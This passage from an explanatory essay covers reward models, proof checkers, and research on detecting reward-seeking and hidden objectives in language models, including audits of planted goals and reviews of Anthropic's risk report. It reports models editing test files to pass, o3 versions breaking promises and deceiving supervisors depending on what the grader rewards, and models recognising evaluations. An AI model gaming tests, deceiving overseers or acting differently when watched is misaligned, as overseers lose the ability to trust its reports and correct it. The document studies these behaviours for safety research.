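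*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers the possibility that some machine concepts can't be translated into human terms at all. The teaching method is poorly suited to finding such concepts because it keeps only those that a weaker network can learn from a few examples, and then confirms them only if people can learn them too. When a grandmaster doesn't improve, as happened with 5 of the 13 concepts, the puzzle scores don't show whether the vector is meaningless, the puzzles were too hard, an hour was too short, or the idea is one that people can't learn.

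## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A grandmaster who disputed one of AlphaZero's moves could at least have played the game out against it, because the rules of chess decide who has won. Many of the tasks that people give to language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, have no comparable rules for settling, for example, whether a business plan was the best one possible.

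### Rewards from checkers and graders

A language model writes one token at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible token. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks.

In a simple version, the model writes several answers to one question and receives a reward for each. Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.25. The learning rule makes every token of the first answer more likely, in proportion to 0.75, and every token of the others less likely, in proportion to 0.25. The first answer may contain a pointless detour or a mistake that happened to do no harm, and the rule makes those tokens more likely too.

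For some tasks a checker computes the reward. A proof verifier can check a proof, and a test suite can run a program on examples with known results. For other tasks the reward comes from a grader's judgement. The grader is often another network, called a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. If it gives two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, its training fits

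$$P(\text{people prefer answer 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

to the recorded choices. A lead of 1 point means that people should prefer the first answer 73 per cent of the time. The scores therefore predict approval, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

Nobody can find the best response by checking every possible one, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ responses of 1,000 tokens. For open-ended tasks, there is also no agreed measure of which response is best.

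A proof verifier avoids both problems, because the highest possible reward is known in advance. If a valid proof earns 1 and nothing earns more, any proof that passes is an optimal response, whereas a high score in an Atari game gives only a lower bound on Q\*. A failed attempt is much less informative, because a valid proof may still exist.

Test suites are weaker checkers because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried, and a model may find a way to pass without solving the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that learned to edit the files containing the tests. These models did very well by their training reward, but, as with the clipped rewards in Seaquest, the best policy for that reward was not the one people wanted.

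### Proofs that nobody could have supplied

Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so there was no known proof to mark the model's work against.

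Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, but that is much less work than finding the proof. The result is then as certain as anything in mathematics, even if no mathematician has understood the argument.

A program can surpass people and still have its results checked against a reference. But the proof checker Lean checks only the finished proof. It doesn't record which ideas the model tried and dropped, or what in the network made it try the steps that worked. A mathematician can learn from the proof why the theorem is true without learning why the model took that approach.

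### When people do the checking

When no checker exists, developers rely on human approval, either directly or through a reward model. Approval is useful only if people approve of right answers more often than wrong ones, and this difference can shrink as models improve.

Suppose an early model gets half of its questions wrong, and reviewers approve every right answer but reject 90 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers they approve 55, of which 5 are wrong. A later model gets only 10 per cent wrong, but its mistakes are subtler, and reviewers reject only 20 per cent of them. They approve 98 answers, of which 8 are wrong. Although the later model is much better, an approved answer is almost as likely to be wrong as before (8 per cent, compared with 9). A wrong answer's chance of approval has risen from 10 to 80 per cent, so training on approval does little to discourage the remaining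 mistakes.

A model could also learn to seek approval itself. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to do what they intend will behave identically to one that does whatever earns reward. The two models can't be distinguished by reward alone, just like the two agents that both pressed the right-hand button in the two-state game. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, looked for a way to distinguish such models, equivalent to swapping the buttons in the game.

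### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model is called reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where a belief is information that the model can state and act on. Reading the model's written reasoning reveals only some reward-seeking. On tests meant to bring it out, two versions of OpenAI's model o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of runs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so in at least 7 per cent of runs the model took such actions without writing about the grader.

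Tests that state the grader's preference in the prompt are also unreliable, because models may recognise that they are being tested. In one run, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A tester who looked only at the final choice would have counted that choice as loyalty to users.

The researchers therefore taught the model this information through further training. They had a language model write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting minutes, describing a world in which the grader rewards one way of writing code and users prefer another. The documents never showed an AI model following either preference, because the trained model might simply have copied it.

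Each test needs two copies of the model. The documents for one copy might state that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy gets the reverse. Let $R_1$ be how often the first copy uses comprehensions and $R_2$ how often the second does. The measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

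and a positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Taking logarithms of the odds allows for habits that are already strong. A rise from 50 to 80 per cent multiplies the odds by four, and so does a rise from 98 to about 99.5 per cent, although the second looks tiny in percentage points.

An earlier design, in which the documents gave only one party's preference, failed. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. The later design removes this ambiguity by using documents that describe two parties with opposite preferences.

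Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in one training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so none of these versions is the o3 that OpenAI released. They tested three coding habits and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and European law as a control. This required retraining 36 copies of each version, 144 in total, on about 20 million tokens each. Checking a motive this way takes far more computation than running the finished model.

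Later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. The balance among the other three changed comparatively little, which is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later versions just absorbed all the documents better. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

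They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it could finish the task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set reversed the two. These are the shares of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
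|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and 68 for the late one. On a second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

The late version broke its promise at a rate close to 87 per cent even before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed when it learned from documents that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. The model could therefore keep its promises, but whether it did depended heavily on what it expected to be rewarded.

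### What this can establish about motives

The experiment changes a belief and measures the effect on behaviour, so it supports a causal claim that recordings alone could not. The claim is still only that the model is sensitive to the grader, and several motives could produce that sensitivity. A model might pursue reward for its own sake, or it might satisfy the grader to keep some other objective from being trained away. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition does not distinguish between these motives. The two could lead to very different behaviour when no grader is present, a situation the test doesn't cover.

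Another possibility is that a model might take the grader's standards as the official requirements of the task and the leadership's wishes as general policy, because the grader belongs to OpenAI in the documents. That would be more a mistake about authority than a desire for reward, but the measure would count it as reward-seeking. This explanation is plausible for the quotation marks and loops but less so for the broken promises. In one run, the late version noted that its plan was explicit deception, then made the promise and broke it. The researchers picked that run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was.

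Højmark and colleagues also assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs in the retrained copies. They did not compare the copies with the originals on a broad range of unrelated tasks. If a new model showed no preference for the grader, they could not easily tell whether it was not reward-seeking or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. All the evidence of an increase comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks.

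### Looking for objectives that researchers planted

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues gave models known objectives, much as others had planted faults in game-playing agents. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. When the grader and users disagreed about whether to use comprehensions, the copy trained to please the grader used them 81 percentage points more often if the grader favoured them than if users did.

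On the three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the copy rather than the measurement, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this copy had learned its new objective least well. They may be right, and the copy did favour users more than the original model did. But if a mismatch between the measurement and the intended objective can mean that training failed to instil that objective, then the intended objective is not a certain ground truth for testing the measurement.

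Another check used the two models that had learned to edit their tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them by reinforcement learning. The version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the average shift was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. These results agree with Redwood's separate judgement that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

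Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model also exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data identified the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This is limited evidence for internal methods, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the data, and only one team had neither.

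Results from a larger set of models are less favourable. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, across 56 models. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours, so direct questions fail by design. They then built an AI investigator that could use different sets of tools. The most effective tools had other language models write many varied prompts for the suspect model, without examining its internals. Tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the investigator, which Rachum and colleagues take as a warning for their own benchmark of repairs.

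Internal methods are hard to judge partly because a method may seem to read the network when it has only prompted the model to reveal something it would have said anyway. In *Pando* (2026), Zhong and colleagues control for this with 720 models trained to follow randomly chosen decision trees. Each tree applies up to four successive tests to a case described by ten labelled fields. For instance, a model that decides on loans might check income first and then, if income is low, check existing debts. Some models explain their decisions truthfully, some falsely, and some not at all. An investigator has to predict a model's decisions in new cases, so the result can be scored exactly.

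When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every internal method. Rachum and colleagues summarise the overall result as showing that most internal methods did not beat questioning on the same budget. This is disappointing, because people want internal methods precisely for models that hide their reasons. The information may still be in the network. Researchers found such information in the Sokoban agent after guessing which concepts to look for and where, but an investigator looking for an unknown objective starts without that guess.

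Success at finding planted objectives may not carry over well to objectives that arise on their own. In AuditBench, models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to investigate than models trained on demonstrations, and better training against confessing made models harder to investigate. The success rate thus depends on how the researchers hid the objective as well as on the tools. Højmark and colleagues suspect that their own three copies, trained on relatively few examples, learned surface patterns more than deep preferences. An objective that forms over a long training run might be more closely tied to the model's abilities, or might not be a single objective.

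Redwood's two models are closer to ordinarily trained models, because they learned to cheat from reward. But nobody specified in advance what objective they should acquire, so interpretations of them can't be checked against an exact answer. Researchers are less certain what a test model has learned when its training more closely resembles ordinary training.

### A safety judgement without an answer key

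Companies have to decide how to use their models without knowing what objectives those models have. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained its reasoning in an August 2026 report. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

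Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents an argument in several layers, so that an error in one need not lead to disaster. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause much harm. It considers severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model in all situations very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the details of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. If a model is misaligned only in certain situations, Anthropic expects monitoring, restricted computing environments and reviews of code changes to prevent most catastrophes.

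Anthropic says that some of these grounds, taken alone, make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if the grounds are at least partly independent. They would be less independent if, for example, earlier models had also passed their tests by recognising that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly with scale. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can hardly count as independent evidence because the reliability of Claude models is in question.

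A clean test result is weaker evidence of alignment the more often a misaligned model would pass. Suppose that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned before testing, and that an aligned model always passes. A pass lowers that chance to about 1 per cent if a misaligned model would pass one time in ten, but only to about 9 per cent if it would pass nine times in ten. Measuring that pass rate requires misaligned models to test, and most of the available ones have objectives that researchers planted.

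Running more tests will not help if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The 3/n rule for clean runs holds only if the tests are a fair sample of normal use, and importance weighting cannot correct for failures that occur only outside tests.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

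Their doubt was partly about monitoring. The version they read included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The behavioural tests had already been a problem in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The main disagreement then was over whether the tests would reveal misalignment in a model that knew it was being evaluated.

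The October review was also a limited check on Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they judged the company's account of its evidence and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change during the publication process.

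Neither side had a better-established method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. The same doubt arose over Leela's endgames, because the tablebases used to test the program may also have been used to correct its training games.

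METR accepted the low estimate mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, a reason that will also weaken as the models improve. A more capable model could do more harm if it were misaligned and might be better at recognising a test.
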